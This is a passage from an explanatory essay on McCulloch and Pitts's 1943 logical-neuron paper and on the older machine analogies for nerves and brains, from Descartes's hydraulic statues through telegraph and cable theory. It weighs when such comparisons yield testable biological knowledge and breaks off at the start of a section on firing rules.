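# McCulloch and Pitts's logical neurons, and how machines modelled on brains changed ideas about brains

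## Neurons, logic gates and comparisons between bodies and machines

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, a short paper that treated the firing of a nerve cell as a statement in logic. They imagined a simplified nerve cell with two states, firing or silent, and worked out what networks of these cells could compute. Their scheme influenced the design of electronic computers and led to the first artificial neural networks, the ancestors of present-day AI systems. Scientists then began to use those machines to explain real brains. Zanin and Papo (2016) suggest in *The ACE Brain* that this paper started the comparison of the brain with a computer.

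Comparisons between bodies and machines are much older than computers. In the 1630s René Descartes explained movement by a hydraulic mechanism like the one that moved statues in Parisian parks, as the biologist Matthew Cobb recounts in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* (2021). Unlike those statues, the computer was designed partly with ideas from a theory of the brain. A biologist who finds that brains resemble computers may therefore have learned something about brains, or may only have rediscovered an assumption about neurons that influenced the computer's design. Some physiology and logic are needed to tell which.

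### The neuron and the all-or-none law

A neuron is a cell that responds to input by producing electrical impulses. Branching extensions called dendrites collect the input, the cell body (or soma) combines it, and a long fibre called the axon carries the output away. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other cells, where an arriving impulse usually releases a chemical that acts on the next cell. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, gives an average of roughly 1,000 synapses per neuron.

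Anatomists once disagreed about whether the nervous system consists of separate cells. Camillo Golgi in Italy held that it was one continuous net, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal in Spain, using laboratory techniques that Golgi had developed, argued for individual cells. The two shared a Nobel Prize in 1906 and, according to *The synapse*, a history of the subject, neither conceded. Cajal's view won, and every later comparison of neurons with switches depends on it, because a continuous net has no separate parts to compare with them.

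At rest, the inside of a neuron is electrically negative relative to the outside, by about 70 millivolts according to CUNY's textbook chapter *Communication Within and Between Neurons*. Excitatory input at a synapse makes the inside less negative, and inhibitory input makes it more negative. Voltage shifts that arrive close together add up or cancel. If the total brings the voltage to a threshold, typically around −50 millivolts, channels in the membrane open and sodium ions rush in. The voltage swings to about +40 millivolts and then falls back. This swing is the impulse, or action potential, and it travels down the axon to the synapses. The neuron cannot fire again for a short time afterwards, called the refractory period.

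Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that every input shifts the neuron's voltage by 5 millivolts. Three excitatory inputs arriving together raise it from −70 to −55 millivolts, and the neuron does not fire. Four raise it to −50, and the neuron fires. Four excitatory inputs and one inhibitory input raise it only to −55, so the neuron does not fire.

Eight excitatory inputs would produce the same impulse as four. Under the all-or-none law, a neuron sends no impulse below its threshold and a full one above it, however strong the stimulus. Henry Pickering Bowditch had found the same pattern in heart muscle in 1871. The Cambridge physiologist Edgar Adrian made the decisive measurements for nerves, finding in 1928 that nerve signals always have a certain size, according to the Nobel Foundation's page *Edgar Adrian*. The physiologist Alan Hodgkin later compared the impulse to a burning fuse of gunpowder.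 *Thinking about the action potential* (Drukarch and Wilhelmus, 2023) discusses this comparison in its history of the subject. A hotter match does not make a bigger flame at the far end of a fuse, because the gunpowder supplies the energy along the whole length, as the nerve fibre does for the impulse.

The all-or-none law applies only to the impulse. Voltage shifts at the synapses are graded, ranging from 0.1 to 40 millivolts according to the CUNY chapter. Adrian also found that a stronger stimulus produces more frequent impulses, and impulses in more fibres, so the brain still receives information about the strength of the stimulus. Describing a neuron as a two-state switch accounts for whether it fires, but leaves out the size of the synaptic voltages, the frequency of impulses and the number of fibres active.

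### Propositions and logic gates

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the door is open". Propositional logic is the study of how the truth of a compound statement depends on the truth of its parts, whatever the parts are about. The words that form compound statements are called connectives, and the most familiar are AND, OR and NOT. A truth table defines a connective by listing its result for every combination of inputs. Here OR is inclusive, so "A or B" is true if either or both are true. The last column shows exclusive OR, which is true when only one of them is.

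| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | NOT A | A or B, not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | true | false | true |
| false | true | false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true | false |

Two inputs give four rows, and each row can come out true or false, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible columns. With *n* inputs the number is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which for five inputs is already over four billion. AND, OR and NOT are nevertheless enough to build every one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) gives the recipe. For each row that should come out true, write down the combination of inputs in that row, then join the results with OR. The last column has two such rows, so it becomes "(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)". (If no row should come out true, "A AND NOT A" will do.)

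A logic gate is a device whose two-valued output is a fixed logical function of its two-valued inputs. Engineers have made gates from relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and air valves. In *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (1938), Claude Shannon, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that circuits of relays and switches obey the same algebra as propositions. He was thinking about telephone exchanges and motor controls rather than nerves.

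Which logical function a device computes, whether it is a switch or a firing neuron, depends partly on which of its physical states people agree to read as "true". Shannon's paper illustrates this. When two switches sit one after the other on a single wire, current flows only if both are closed, so if "closed" stands for "true", the pair computes AND. Shannon chose the opposite convention, in which 1, or "true", stands for an open circuit. The pair is open if either switch is open, so under his convention the same two switches compute OR.

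The university course chapter *Building Logic from Neurons* shows that a threshold is enough to make a logic gate. A unit with two excitatory inputs, each worth 1 when on and 0 when off, is an AND gate if its threshold is 2, because it fires only when both inputs are on. If the threshold is 1, the unit fires when at least one input is on, which makes it an OR gate. A NOT gate has a constant excitation that keeps the unit firing and one inhibitory input that can silence it.

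No single unit of this kind can compute the exclusive "or". The unit would have to stay silent with no input but fire for A alone and for B alone, so both inputs would have to be excitatory. But two excitatory inputs together give more excitation than either one, so the unit would also fire when A and B are both active, when it should stay silent. Several units connected by the method described above can compute the function.

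### The organism-machine loop

Someone who knew both the physiology and the logic might understandably put them together. McCulloch and Pitts's work is one of many instances of a four-step sequence, called here the organism-machine loop.

1. Someone chooses a trait of organisms.
2. They simplify it, leaving out what seems inessential.
3. They build a device or a formalism from the simplified trait, and it develops by its own rules. Engineers make the device faster or cheaper; mathematicians prove theorems about the formalism.
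4. They, or other people, describe organisms in the device's terms.

McCulloch and Pitts based their formal neuron on the all-or-none law and simplified the rest. In their model, a fixed number of active synapses is always enough to fire the cell, one active inhibitory synapse always blocks it, and the wiring never changes. *Exploring Structures of Inferential Mechanisms through Simplistic Digital Circuits* (2025) recounts how the formal neuron inspired threshold logic, a kind of circuit theory that engineers later used in electronics. By 1949 McCulloch was proposing to treat the physiology of the real neuron "as if it were a component relay of a computing machine" (quoted in Cobb's *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*).

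The simplifying step produces what philosophers of science call an idealisation, a deliberate simplification known to be false of the real thing. This is reasonable, because nobody could reason about a cell with a thousand graded inputs without leaving something out. It becomes a problem if people have forgotten what they left out by the time they return to biology, and treat the idealisation as a discovery.

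Ordinary teaching can also use computers to explain neurons. The CUNY chapter explains the all-or-none impulse to students by comparing it to binary code, where a value is 0 or 1 and never 0.5. Students today may well learn about computers before they learn about nerve impulses. The comparison is accurate for the impulse, but the inputs vary in strength, as the chapter goes on to explain. A reader who stopped at the binary code would mistake McCulloch and Pitts's idealisation for a fact about neurons.

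### Four claims about brains and machines

People who compare brains with machines may be making any of four claims:

- A brain is like a machine in some respect.
- A machine is a useful model of a brain.
- A brain is literally a machine of that kind.
- A machine that resembles a brain has the brain's abilities.

Good evidence for one of these claims can be very poor evidence for another, and much of the argument over the last eighty years comes from confusing them.

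The brain resembles many things in some respect. *The Brain is…*, a survey of how biomedical papers define the brain, found it described as a computer in some disciplines and as a prediction machine or a lipid-rich organ in others, and all of these descriptions can be true together. The commentary *Evolved biocultural beings (who invented computers)* points out that people have always likened the brain to the most advanced technology of their day, so there is no reason to think that the computer is the right choice. This is a fair warning against concluding that the brain is a computer because it resembles one, but it does not show that the comparison is wrong. The hydraulic theory failed because people cut nerves open and found none of the fluid it proposed, not because it was fashionable.

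A machine must do more than resemble something to be a useful model of it. The word "current" began as a water metaphor and became part of electrical theory when physicists attached equations to it. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker have complained that nothing comparable supports the use of psychological words for brain processes. *Minds, Brains, and Capacities* contrasts this complaint with a reply by Carrie Figdor, who argues that some recent theories do have the mathematics. One of her examples is the temporal difference model, in which learning depends on the gap between successive predictions of reward. This dispute is about psychological words, but the same standard applies to machines. A model is useful because of quantitative relations that someone can check, and it need not share the nature of the thing it models. Advocates of what philosophers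 call weak AI simulate minds on computers in order to study them, without holding that the simulation has mental states. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) contrasts this with strong AI, the project of realising mental states in a computer.

People who claim that brains literally are machines of a certain kind often also claim that such machines have the brain's abilities. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon combined the two claims in their physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a device that stores symbols and manipulates them by rules. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that being such a system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. If it is necessary, the human brain must be a physical symbol system, and if it is sufficient, a large enough machine of this type will be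 intelligent. A discovery that brains do not work by manipulating symbols would refute the claim of necessity but not the claim of sufficiency, because there might be more than one way to be intelligent.

### A test for circular reasoning

Describing an organism in a machine's terms produces new knowledge about the organism only when the description leads to a biological prediction that could have failed, and doesn't just repeat the assumptions used to simplify the organism.

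Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the squid giant axon is a good example of a testable comparison between a body and a machine. They treated the axon as an electrical circuit, with the membrane as a capacitor and the pathways for ions as resistors, and borrowed an equation that Lord Kelvin and others had developed for signals in underwater telegraph cables. They fitted the model to one set of experiments, and according to Drukarch and Wilhelmus, it then predicted the shape, size, threshold and speed of the travelling impulse with remarkable accuracy. The ion channels in the model were only a concept at the time, and physiologists needed decades and a new recording technique to show that they were real structures in the membrane. Drukarch and Wilhelmus still consider the model incomplete, because it does not account for the mechanical, thermal and optical changes that accompany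 an impulse. The circuit is an excellent model of an axon's electrical behaviour, but this does not show that an axon is only a circuit.

Near the end of their paper, McCulloch and Pitts conclude that in psychology "the fundamental relations are those of two-valued logic". This follows from their initial assumption that neurons are two-valued. They did not draw on observations of anyone thinking, and no such observation could have overturned the conclusion without first overturning the assumption. In *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini also traces to them the wider mistake of believing that one can establish a priori that cognition is computation. Piccinini does think that the brain computes, but he bases this on an independent account of what computation is, and leaves open whether the brain's computation is digital, analogue or of a distinct kind.

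A prediction that fails is still a good result by this standard. Descartes's hydraulic theory was wrong, but people could discover this by cutting nerves, which gives it an advantage over a theory that no observation could disprove. The prediction must concern something the builders had not already put into the model, since reproducing the data used to set its parameters is no achievement.

A model can correctly predict what a brain will do while using a different mechanism. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), a paper on what large AI models can do for neuroscience, warns that such models may become better at prediction as they grow without coming any closer to the mechanisms that evolution produced. A successful prediction therefore supports a claim about mechanism only if some other mechanism would have led to a different prediction.

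## Fountains, automata and telegraphs as explanations of the body, 1630s to 1930s

René Descartes wrote his *Treatise on the Human Being* (also known as the *Treatise of Man*) between 1630 and 1633, but held it back when the Church condemned Galileo. It came out after his death, in Latin in 1662 and in French in 1664. Descartes asks the reader to suppose "a statue or machine made of earth", which God has made as similar to us as possible, and explains how this imaginary machine could walk, eat, breathe and remember without a soul. His account applies to real people only if the machine resembles them on the inside too.

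### Descartes's machine of earth

In Descartes's account, the heart powers the machine. A fire like any other burns in it, and the heat drives blood towards the brain. The arteries around a small gland near the middle of the brain, now called the pineal gland, have holes so narrow that only the finest and fastest particles of blood can get through. Descartes called these particles the animal spirits, but they are ordinary matter, something like a wind or a very pure flame. They flow from the gland into the cavities of the brain, then through pores into the nerves, which are hollow tubes leading to the muscles. A muscle that fills with spirits swells and shortens, pulling on a limb.

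Descartes matched the water-driven statues of the royal gardens to the body part by part.

| In the garden | In the body |
|---|---|
| Water | Animal spirits |
| The source of the water | The heart |
| Pipes | Nerves |
| Engines and springs | Muscles and tendons |
| The control pit where the pipes meet | The cavities of the brain |
| Visitors who tread on certain flagstones | Objects that act on the sense organs |
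| The man in charge of the fountains | The rational soul |

A visitor who walked towards a statue of Diana bathing stepped on a flagstone that made the statue hide in the reeds. If he followed it, a statue of Neptune came forward and threatened him with a trident. The visitor set off these movements unintentionally, and the fountain did not need to be aware of him to produce them.

Descartes explained in the same way how a person pulls a foot away from a fire:

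1. Fast-moving particles from the fire push against the skin of the foot.
2. The skin tugs on a thin thread that runs inside the nerve up to the brain.
3. The thread opens a pore at its upper end, much as pulling a cord rings a bell in another room.
4. Animal spirits flow out of the brain's cavity through the open pore and down the tube of the nerve.
5. They fill the muscles that draw the foot back. Others go to the muscles that turn the eyes and head towards the fire and bring the hands round to protect the body.

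Psychology textbooks often present this as the first account of a reflex. Macmillan's *Descartes' depiction of a reflex* points out that nerves work by electricity, not by pulling threads or channelling fluid. However, *Deweyan Reflex Arc*, a history of the concept, denies that Descartes used either the word or the idea, and reports that several scholars credit the English physician Thomas Willis instead.

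Descartes meant the machine to do much more than pull back a foot. The philosopher Hatfield, in *The Passions of the soul and Descartes's machine psychology*, argues that Descartes designed a whole psychology without a mind. The spirits' route depends on what the senses are doing, the inborn layout of the brain's tubes, the state of the spirits themselves, and how earlier experience has changed the tubes. Someone who has run from a bear before will therefore start running from the next one before feeling any fear. The brain process that starts the legs moving also causes the fear, which then inclines the person to go along with what the body is already doing.

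Descartes attributed the feeling of fear to the soul, along with all conscious sensation, judgement and will. If the threads in a nerve snap, the machine produces a movement in the brain, which causes the soul to feel pain. The soul can also overrule the machine, so a person can decide to stand still in front of the bear. He thought that animals have no such soul, because they show no sign of language or invention, and that the machine produces everything they do.

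In the fountain comparison, the soul is the man in the control pit, who can start, stop or redirect the water. The comparison accounts for what happens once he has turned a tap, but not for how he decides which one to turn. Descartes promised to describe the soul and its union with the body after describing the body, but the treatise breaks off before he does so.

### Steno's objection

The Danish anatomist Nicolas Steno used dissection to check Descartes's account of the brain. In 1665 he lectured on the brain at the Paris salon of Melchisédec Thévenot, who printed the lecture four years later. Descartes had claimed that the pineal gland hangs loosely among small arteries at the entrance to the brain's cavities, and tilts to aim the spirits at one pore or another. According to *Anatomy, Mechanism and Anthropology* (Andrault, 2016), Steno found that the gland is not at the entrance to the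 cavities, that it cannot lean from side to side without tearing, and that the vessels around it are veins. These findings undermined Descartes's explanations of perception, attention and voluntary movement, which all relied on the tilting gland.

Steno said he would have been content to admire Descartes's treatise as "the description of a nice machine all of his invention", if other people had not taken it for an exact report of what lies inside the human body. He thought the invention was useful because Descartes had at least shown what a full explanation of the brain's functions would look like, while other writers had only named them.

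Louis de La Forge, a physician who wrote the commentary printed with the French edition, defended Descartes's theory. Its important parts are pores and spirits too small to see, and he argued that anatomists who describe the visible brain are like people who describe the case of a watch. The brain of a dead calf may also be more tightly packed than a living one, so a gland that is fixed in a dead brain might still move in a living one. These points are reasonable, and Steno himself complained that removing a brain from the skull damaged it. But La Forge's defence protects the theory by relying on parts that nobody could observe. Steno replied in effect that many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, and that only observation could show which one actually does.

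Steno, too, called the brain a machine. He argued that people can understand a machine only if its maker explains it or if they take it apart to the last spring and examine the pieces separately and together. The brain's maker had not explained it, so anatomists had to take it apart. Steno thus used the comparison to argue for dissection, whereas Descartes had used it to form hypotheses about hidden parts.

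The Dutch microscopist Jan Swammerdam tested another part of the theory. If a muscle shortens because fluid pours into it from the nerve, it should take up more room. Swammerdam sealed a frog's muscle in a glass vessel with a drop of water in its narrow neck, so that any swelling would push the drop upwards. When he irritated the nerve, the muscle contracted but the drop did not rise. He had no very good alternative to the spirits. *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* recounts his suggestion that movement might pass down a nerve like a vibration along a plank, though he could not explain how.

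### Vaucanson's automata

Descartes had only imagined his machine, but in the 1730s the French engineer Jacques de Vaucanson began to build automata. In 1738 he exhibited a life-sized figure in Paris that actually played the flute. Bellows supplied the air, the lips and a metal tongue shaped it, and the fingers covered the holes. A mechanical piper with a drum followed, then a duck that moved its wings, drank, ate grain and, after a pause, excreted. Vaucanson sold the three figures in 1743, and their new owners toured Europe with them.

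While building his mechanical piper, Vaucanson found that the breath pressure needed for a note depended partly on the note before it. He had assumed that each note needed its own fixed pressure, and the machine played badly until he allowed for the effect. Human pipers made this adjustment without knowing it. This was a discovery about pipes and piping, and Vaucanson would probably not have made it if he had only watched musicians.

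Vaucanson claimed that his duck digested food as real animals do, by dissolving it. Physiologists were then arguing over whether stomachs dissolve food or grind it, so a duck that digested this way would have shown that dissolving could work. But the grain stopped at the bottom of the duck's throat, and someone loaded imitation droppings into its rear before each performance. An observer worked this out in the 1780s, partly because the droppings came too soon after the meal for anything to have dissolved. The naturalist René-Antoine de Réaumur settled the argument in 1752 with an experiment on a live bird of prey. He made it swallow meat inside small, open-ended metal tubes, and the meat dissolved even though the tubes kept it from being ground.

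Riskin (2003), in *The Defecating Duck, Or, The Ambiguous Origins of Artificial Life*, treats the duck as an unlikely ancestor of modern machines that simulate animals and intelligence, and argues that we still live in the age it began. Her argument does not depend on the duck having actually digested food. Builders of automata were finding out by trial which features of life a machine could reproduce, and each success or failure moved the line between life and machinery. The duck suggested that animals are machines but also, because its droppings came from a hidden store, that they are not. Riskin is persuasive about why people built such things. The duck was worthless as evidence about digestion, though, because it matched only the behaviour that an audience could see, which any mechanism that produced droppings on cue could have matched.

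### Nerves as telegraph wires

By the middle of the nineteenth century physiologists had good evidence that nerves are electrical. In the 1840s Emil du Bois-Reymond, in Berlin, detected a brief electrical change in active nerves. The telegraph was then spreading across Europe, and in a lecture of 1851 du Bois-Reymond said that the animal body had always contained a model of it. He thought the two might be similar in their causes as well as their effects. The English inventor Alfred Smee had gone further in 1850, claiming that animals literally have electric telegraphs inside them. People also described the telegraph as the nervous system of the country.

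Taken literally, this implied that nerve signals were almost instantaneous. Du Bois-Reymond's friend Hermann von Helmholtz measured their speed in 1850. He stimulated a frog's nerve at two points, one further from the muscle than the other, and compared the delays before the muscle twitched. Dividing the extra distance by the extra delay, he got about 27 metres per second, which was far too slow for a current flowing as it does in a copper wire.

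Helmholtz still used the comparison, but for a different purpose. In 1863 he pointed out that the same kind of telegraph wire can ring a bell, explode a mine or decompose water, depending on the apparatus at its end. He argued that nerves also all carry the same kind of signal, and that we see light and hear sound because of how the brain interprets signals from different nerves. His claim about the signal could have turned out false, but physiologists could not test it properly until the 1920s.

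Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who argued that nerve cells are separate, used the telegraph to explain the parts of a neuron, with one apparatus for receiving currents, one for transmitting them and one for distributing them. He thought the comparison failed because a telegraph grid is rigid, whereas he believed that mental exercise could improve the brain, especially while it was developing. The French philosopher Henri Bergson compared the brain to a kind of central telephone exchange, which puts calls through or keeps them waiting. The telephone exchange removed part of this difficulty, because an operator can connect any caller to any other, but it only switches between existing lines, and Cajal was describing the growth of new ones.

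### The nerve fibre as a leaky cable

One part of the comparison with telegraphs did become a quantitative theory. In 1855 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out why signals became slow and blurred in long undersea cables. These cables had a copper core and an insulating sheath, with salt water outside. Charge had to build up across the sheath at each point before the voltage further along could rise, and Kelvin described this process with Joseph Fourier's equation for the spread of heat. Ludimar Hermann and other physiologists later recognised the same layout in a nerve fibre, where a thin membrane separates the salty fluids inside and outside. The membrane is a much poorer insulator than a cable's sheath, so current leakage matters a great deal.

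For a fibre with uniform properties the equation is

λ² ∂²V/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + V

Here V is the change in voltage from its resting value, x is distance along the fibre and t is time. The time constant τ measures how slowly the membrane charges, and the length constant λ measures how far a voltage spreads before it leaks away. If an experimenter holds one point of a long fibre at a steady voltage V₀, the voltage at distance x settles at

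V = V₀ e^(−x/λ)

The voltage therefore falls to 37% of its starting value after one length constant, to 14% after two and to 5% after three.

The length constant depends on two resistances. Current that leaks out must cross the membrane. One centimetre of fibre with diameter d has a membrane area of πd, so its resistance to leakage is Rm/(πd), where Rm is the resistance of one square centimetre of membrane. Current that continues along the fibre must pass through the core, which has a cross-section of πd²/4. The core's resistance per centimetre is therefore 4Ri/(πd²), where Ri is the resistivity of the fluid inside. The length constant is the square root of the first divided by the second:

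λ = √((d/4)(Rm/Ri))

A fibre 2 micrometres across, with Rm of 10,000 ohm cm² and Ri of 100 ohm cm, has a length constant of about 0.7 mm. Here d/4 is 0.00005 cm and Rm/Ri is 100 cm, so their product is 0.005 cm², and its square root is about 0.07 cm. A fibre four times as thick would have a length constant only twice as long.

These distances are tiny for a nerve that has to reach a foot. After one centimetre, about fourteen length constants, less than a millionth of the original voltage would be left. A nerve fibre that was only a cable could not carry a signal to the foot, so something must renew the signal along the way. Cable theory also shows how this could happen. An impulse changes the membrane voltage by about 110 millivolts, and a resting patch needs a rise of only about 20 to reach its threshold. In the fibre above, a steady 110 millivolts would fall to 20 millivolts over 1.2 mm.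 A real impulse is too brief to charge the membrane fully, so its reach is shorter, but it can still trigger the patch just ahead, which then produces a full impulse of its own.

In the late 1930s, in Cambridge, Alan Hodgkin tested this account, in which current spreading ahead of the impulse excites the next patch of nerve. He blocked a short stretch of a frog's nerve so that impulses could not get through, and found a small voltage beyond the block that faded over a few millimetres. While the voltage lasted, the nerve was easier to excite. If the account was right, making it harder for current to flow outside the fibre should also slow the impulse. Hodgkin moved single fibres from sea water into oil, which conducts far less well, and the impulse slowed. If the impulse were a chemical reaction moving along the inside of the fibre, like a flame along a fuse, there would be no reason to expect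 the oil to slow it.

### Lillie's iron wire

Cable theory explains how current spreads from one patch to the next, but not how each patch renews the signal. The American physiologist Ralph Lillie modelled the renewal with an iron wire, which he studied from about 1918 into the 1930s. He put the wire in strong nitric acid, where it quickly grew a thin protective film and stopped reacting. If he scratched the wire or touched it with zinc, the film broke down at that spot. Current then flowed between the bare iron and the covered iron next to it, which broke down the neighbouring film too. In this way the disturbance ran to the far end of the wire, and the film re-formed behind it.

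Like a nerve, the wire follows an all-or-none law and has a refractory period. It is a better model than a fuse because it can recover, whereas gunpowder burns only once. Willis was already comparing nerves with lines of gunpowder in the seventeenth century, according to *Machine and Organism*, an essay by the French philosopher and historian of medicine Georges Canguilhem.

Lillie already knew about these features of nerves, so reproducing them proved rather little. His 1925 experiment was more valuable. He covered most of the wire with pieces of glass tubing, leaving short gaps, and the wave travelled faster because it could jump from gap to gap. Many vertebrate nerve fibres have a fatty sheath, called myelin, with small gaps at regular intervals, and Lillie suggested that impulses might jump along these fibres in the same way. Ichiji Tasaki in Japan and others found from the late 1930s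 onwards that they do. The wire and the fibre are made of different materials, but the prediction relied only on a pattern they share, in which local currents renew themselves.

### Adrian's amplifier

A nerve is a bundle of fibres, often thousands, and the electrical change in a single fibre was far too small for nineteenth-century instruments to record. Edgar Adrian solved this in the 1920s with vacuum tubes, which radio engineers used to amplify faint signals and which later served as switches in the first electronic computers. In 1926 he and the Swedish physiologist Yngve Zotterman cut away at the nerve from a small frog muscle until one active fibre was left, then recorded its impulses as they stretched the muscle with weights. A heavier weight made the impulses more frequent but no larger, which helped to establish the all-or-none law for nerves. Other sense organs gave much the same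 result, as Helmholtz's argument of 1863 had implied.

Adrian's amplifier enlarged signals in proportion to their size, so impulses of different sizes would have looked different on his records. The uniformity of the impulses therefore did not come from the amplifier. The tube served as a measuring instrument, and researchers could trust it without believing that a nerve resembled a radio.

The language Adrian used for his results is harder to justify. He wrote of sensory "messages" and compared them to a string of dots in Morse code. The comparison came easily because he could connect the amplifier to a loudspeaker and hear the nerve clicking like a telegraph receiver. But telegraph operators agree beforehand on what the dots stand for. Adrian had measured the size and timing of the impulses and how they changed with the stimulus, but he had not shown that anything in the brain reads them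 as a code.

### Canguilhem's argument

Canguilhem thought there was something circular about the whole tradition. His essay began as a lecture in 1946–47, and most of it concerns Descartes, but he meant the argument to cover mechanical explanations of life in general. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A mechanical model of the body presupposes a living original. Descartes's God builds a machine to resemble us, so our bodies must come first.
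2. Physical causes can explain how a machine runs, but not why it exists. People build machines to serve human ends.
3. Machines do not build other machines. They come from living beings, and a tool extends what the body already does, as a hammer extends the striking arm.
4. Tools and machines are therefore in effect organs of the human species.
5. To explain an organ by a machine is then to explain an organ by means of itself.

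Canguilhem starts from a fair reading of Descartes and rightly points out that Descartes moved all of the body's purpose to the moment when God designs it. Purpose only seems to be missing because everything in the machine happens by pushing and pulling. Canguilhem cites Steno in support, and Steno did see that Descartes's man was not the man anatomists study. But Andrault shows that Steno is an awkward ally, because he objected to Descartes's guesses about the machine and himself thought the brain was a machine.

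The third step relies on the German philosopher Ernst Kapp, who argued in 1877 that tools are projections of human organs. Canguilhem concedes that this works for hammers and levers but not for fire or the wheel, since no part of the body burns or rotates. These exceptions matter because the conclusion follows only if everything a machine contributes to the explanation originally came from an organ.

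Cable theory is a useful test case because Kapp himself had compared undersea cables with nerves. Living people made the telegraph cable for human ends, but Kelvin's equation came from the study of heat and holds for any leaky conductor, regardless of who made it or why. Physiologists can measure a fibre's diameter and the resistances of its membrane and core, calculate how far a voltage should spread, and check the result. The theory could have been wrong about nerves, and its passive version was, because a fibre that did not renew the signal could not carry it to the foot. So the fifth step does not follow from the other four. Applying the physical laws that describe a machine to a body is not circular just because people made the machine.

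Fiant (2018), in *Canguilhem and the Machine Metaphor in Life Sciences*, distinguishes three uses of a scientific metaphor: to suggest hypotheses, to explain an idea to others, and to serve as the theory itself. She reads Canguilhem as objecting only to the third. Even that objection is too strict if it rules out cable theory, which began as a comparison and became an accepted part of nerve physiology.

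Canguilhem's case is stronger when he describes what mechanical models leave out. Organisms build, maintain and repair themselves, while a machine needs a mechanic. In his view, even self-regulating machines depend on people, who build the regulators. His best evidence comes from embryos. When the biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, each grew into a complete larva, whereas half a telegraph cable cannot grow into a whole one. Organs can also take on new functions. In a French experiment, a rabbit's placenta that had been moved out of the womb attached itself to the intestine, and the pregnancy came to term there. Fiant notes that Canguilhem did not expect a list of such differences to convince many people, and adds that technical progress keeps supplying new machines that revive the comparison.

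This counts against some of the words physiologists used for their measurements, but not against cable theory, which was never meant to explain how a nerve fibre grows or what it is for. It is a physical fact that a voltage spreads along a fibre, but calling the voltage a signal or a message implies that it has a purpose. Telegraph engineers had a purpose in mind before they laid any wire, whereas Adrian's records could not show what a nerve's impulses were for. A physiologist who wants to speak of messages has to find out what the animal does with the impulses.

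## The 1943 paper: neurons treated as propositions

Warren McCulloch thought that every nerve impulse carries a very simple message, the proposition that the events needed to trigger it have just occurred. He came to this view through logic and psychology, before he had a theory of nerves.

### Psychons and nerve networks before 1943

McCulloch (1898–1969) studied philosophy and psychology before he qualified as a doctor, and he hoped to explain knowledge through the physiology of the brain. In *What Is a Number, That a Man May Know It*, McCulloch (1960) recalled that in 1923 he tried to invent a smallest possible mental event, the "psychon". A psychon either happened or did not, and it happened only if its cause had happened. It "proposed" to later psychons that its cause had happened, and several psychons could combine into more complicated propositions. In 1929 it occurred to him that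 the all-or-none impulses of neurons might be such events.

Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that McCulloch's later recollections are the only record of this early work. If they are right, he applied logic to neurons well before anyone modelled a machine on them, and he wanted two-valued events before he found any in the nervous system. He could not finish the theory alone, because a closed loop of neurons seemed to make an event one of its own causes.

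A group at the University of Chicago, led by the Ukrainian-born physicist Nicolas Rashevsky, was already modelling nerve networks using differential equations, which describe smoothly changing quantities, rather than logic. In Rashevsky's model, a stimulus produces an exciting factor and an inhibiting factor in a nerve fibre, and the balance between them determines the fibre's activity. When critics said his cells were too simple to be real, he replied that physicists also begin with things that do not exist, such as ideal fluids, and approach reality gradually.

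Walter Pitts (1923–1969) joined this group as a teenager without enrolling at the university. In papers of 1942 and 1943 he simplified the network theory of his colleague Alston Householder by assuming that impulses take the same time to cross every link, so that time advances in equal steps. He also posed the reverse problem of finding a network that produces a given pattern of activity. Both ideas reappear in the joint paper. Piccinini credits the use of logic to McCulloch, since nobody in Rashevsky's group had described networks that way before he arrived.

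Accounts of how McCulloch and Pitts met differ. Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, places the meeting in 1941 at Rashevsky's seminar, where McCulloch was presenting his ideas. Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, writes that Pitts's friend Jerome Lettvin, a medical student, introduced them early in 1942. Pitts soon moved in with McCulloch's family and did most of the technical work.

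The better-known stories about Pitts are doubtful. In one, bullies chase the twelve-year-old Pitts into a library, where he spends three days reading Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, then writes to Russell about its mistakes. In another, he befriends an old man called Bert in a Chicago park, who turns out to be Russell. Pitts destroyed much of his work and left few papers to check these stories against. Piccinini thinks McCulloch spread some of the fictions, and Cowan, in an admiring portrait, calls McCulloch a "teller of tall tales".

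### Five assumptions

McCulloch and Pitts began from five physical assumptions, and they knew that some of them were false.

| Assumption | What the authors knew about it |
|---|---|
| A neuron's activity is all-or-none. | Physiologists accepted this as a law of nerve. |
| A fixed number of excitatory synapses, active at nearly the same moment, is always enough to fire a neuron, whatever it did before and wherever the synapses are. | False. A neuron cannot fire at all just after an impulse, and its excitability then rises and falls before it settles. |
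| The only delay that matters is the delay at synapses. | An approximation. Thin fibres conduct at under 1 metre per second and thick ones at over 150, but the thin ones are usually short. |
| One active inhibitory synapse always prevents firing. | Undecided. Inhibition might only make firing harder. |
| The structure of the net never changes. | False. Learning changes it permanently. |

Piccinini says McCulloch and Pitts admitted that their assumption about inhibition was also false, but they wrote only that experiments had not settled the question.

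In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, a 1951 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, the logician Stephen Kleene pointed out two more assumptions missing from the list. All the neurons in a net can fire only at the same moments, as if they shared a clock, and none ever malfunctions. Kleene called the second assumption unreasonable for living cells, though he thought duplicate circuits could make a net of unreliable neurons fairly dependable. The common clock matters more to the theory. It allowed McCulloch and Pitts to replace Rashevsky's smoothly varying quantities with a list of which neurons fire at each step, which logic can describe exactly. They cited no evidence that real neurons share a clock, nor any other physiology, and their three references are all to books on logic.

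### The firing rule and four basic nets

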